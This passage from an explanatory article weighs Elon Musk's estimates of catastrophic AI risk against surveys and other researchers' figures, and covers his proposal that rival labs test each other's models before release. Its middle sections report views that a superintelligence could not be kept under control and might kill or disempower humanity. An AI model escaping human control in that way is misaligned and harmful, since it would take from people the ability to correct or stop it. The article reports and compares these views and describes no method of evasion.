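Musk proposed that competitors test one another's models before release because, as he said at the summit, "you can't grade your own homework". Each company would give its rivals a week or two of access. If they found a danger and the developer did nothing about it, they would alert the government. He compared this to the American film industry rating its own films. It is a sensible idea, and companies could start without waiting for a new law. Musk would also give up little. He said Anthropic was ahead of him, and a company that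 is behind gains from an early look at the leader's work, even if, as he argued, access logs would reveal any attempt to copy it.

Someone at the summit also mocked AI companies for telling the public that AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they want. 澎湃新闻 and a video caption in 华尔街见闻's *马斯克吐槽AI巨头* attribute the joke to Musk, but 华尔街见闻's own transcript attributes it to the host. If Musk made the joke, it also described his own position fairly closely.

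Musk isn't necessarily lying. Mowshowitz, who considers him an unreliable narrator in general, thinks he deals with the risk in ways that let him justify his actions and sleep at night. That is more plausible than a deliberate sales pitch, but it makes his attitude hard to separate from his interests, since deciding to build AI gave him a strong reason to find the optimistic view persuasive.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

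Musk's later figure of 10 to 20 percent is not unusual. In the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, whose timeline he disputed in 2017, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had the same median for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Musk's later figure is therefore two to four times the median and close to the mean. If his 2017 estimate meant a 90 to 95 percent chance of catastrophe, it was 18 or 19 times the 2016 median.

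Individual estimates vary much more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave one of the most alarming recent figures. Tom's Hardware reported it in September 2026 in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, after a colleague of Hubinger's resigned in protest at the pace of development.

| Person and date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster, April 2025 | 70 to 80% | "Doom", without a fixed definition |
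| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher, October 2026 | 50% | "Doom", if superintelligence arrives |

Hubinger's number is the lowest in the table, but it covers only extinction within the next ten years, so it may be as worrying as Amodei's.

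Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99.9 percent or higher, objected in 2024 that Musk's figure was too low. He thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, so the only safe course is not to build one. By 2026 Musk agreed that such control was impossible. Their numbers therefore differ so widely because they disagree about whether an AI that nobody controls would treat people well. Musk thinks it would, based on the theory about curiosity.

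Sceptics think Musk's estimate of the risk is far too high. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the chance of AI wiping people out below 0.01 percent and has called it less likely than an asteroid doing so. The investor Marc Andreessen puts it at zero. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave no number at the All-In Summit but argued that safety is an engineering problem and that the industry should build AI safely rather than slow down. Nvidia sells AI chips, so the suspicion that a person's interests shape their view applies to Huang at least as much as to Musk.

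The writer Isaac King and other critics complain that people who exchange P(doom) figures are often not talking about the same thing. In 2023, for example, the researcher Paul Christiano gave a probability of about 50 percent that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20 percent for extinction. An interviewer could truthfully report either figure as his P(doom). The same difference in definitions could explain much of the gap between Musk's two figures.

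The 10 to 20 percent figure also may not be entirely Musk's own. He first gave it while agreeing with Hinton, who explained in June 2024 that his personal impression was above 50 percent, but that he had lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent to account for other experts' opinions. Because Hinton's figure already averages in other people's views, Musk's agreement with it adds very little new information.

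Musk can give better-founded probabilities when he has evidence to base them on. At the All-In Summit, the host asked how likely SpaceX was to succeed at its first attempt to catch the Starship spacecraft with a launch tower. According to 李's transcript, Musk answered at least 50 to 60 percent, because the ship's simulated landing over the ocean on the previous flight had been accurate enough for a tower to catch it. He has not described a comparable test as the basis for any of his AI figures.
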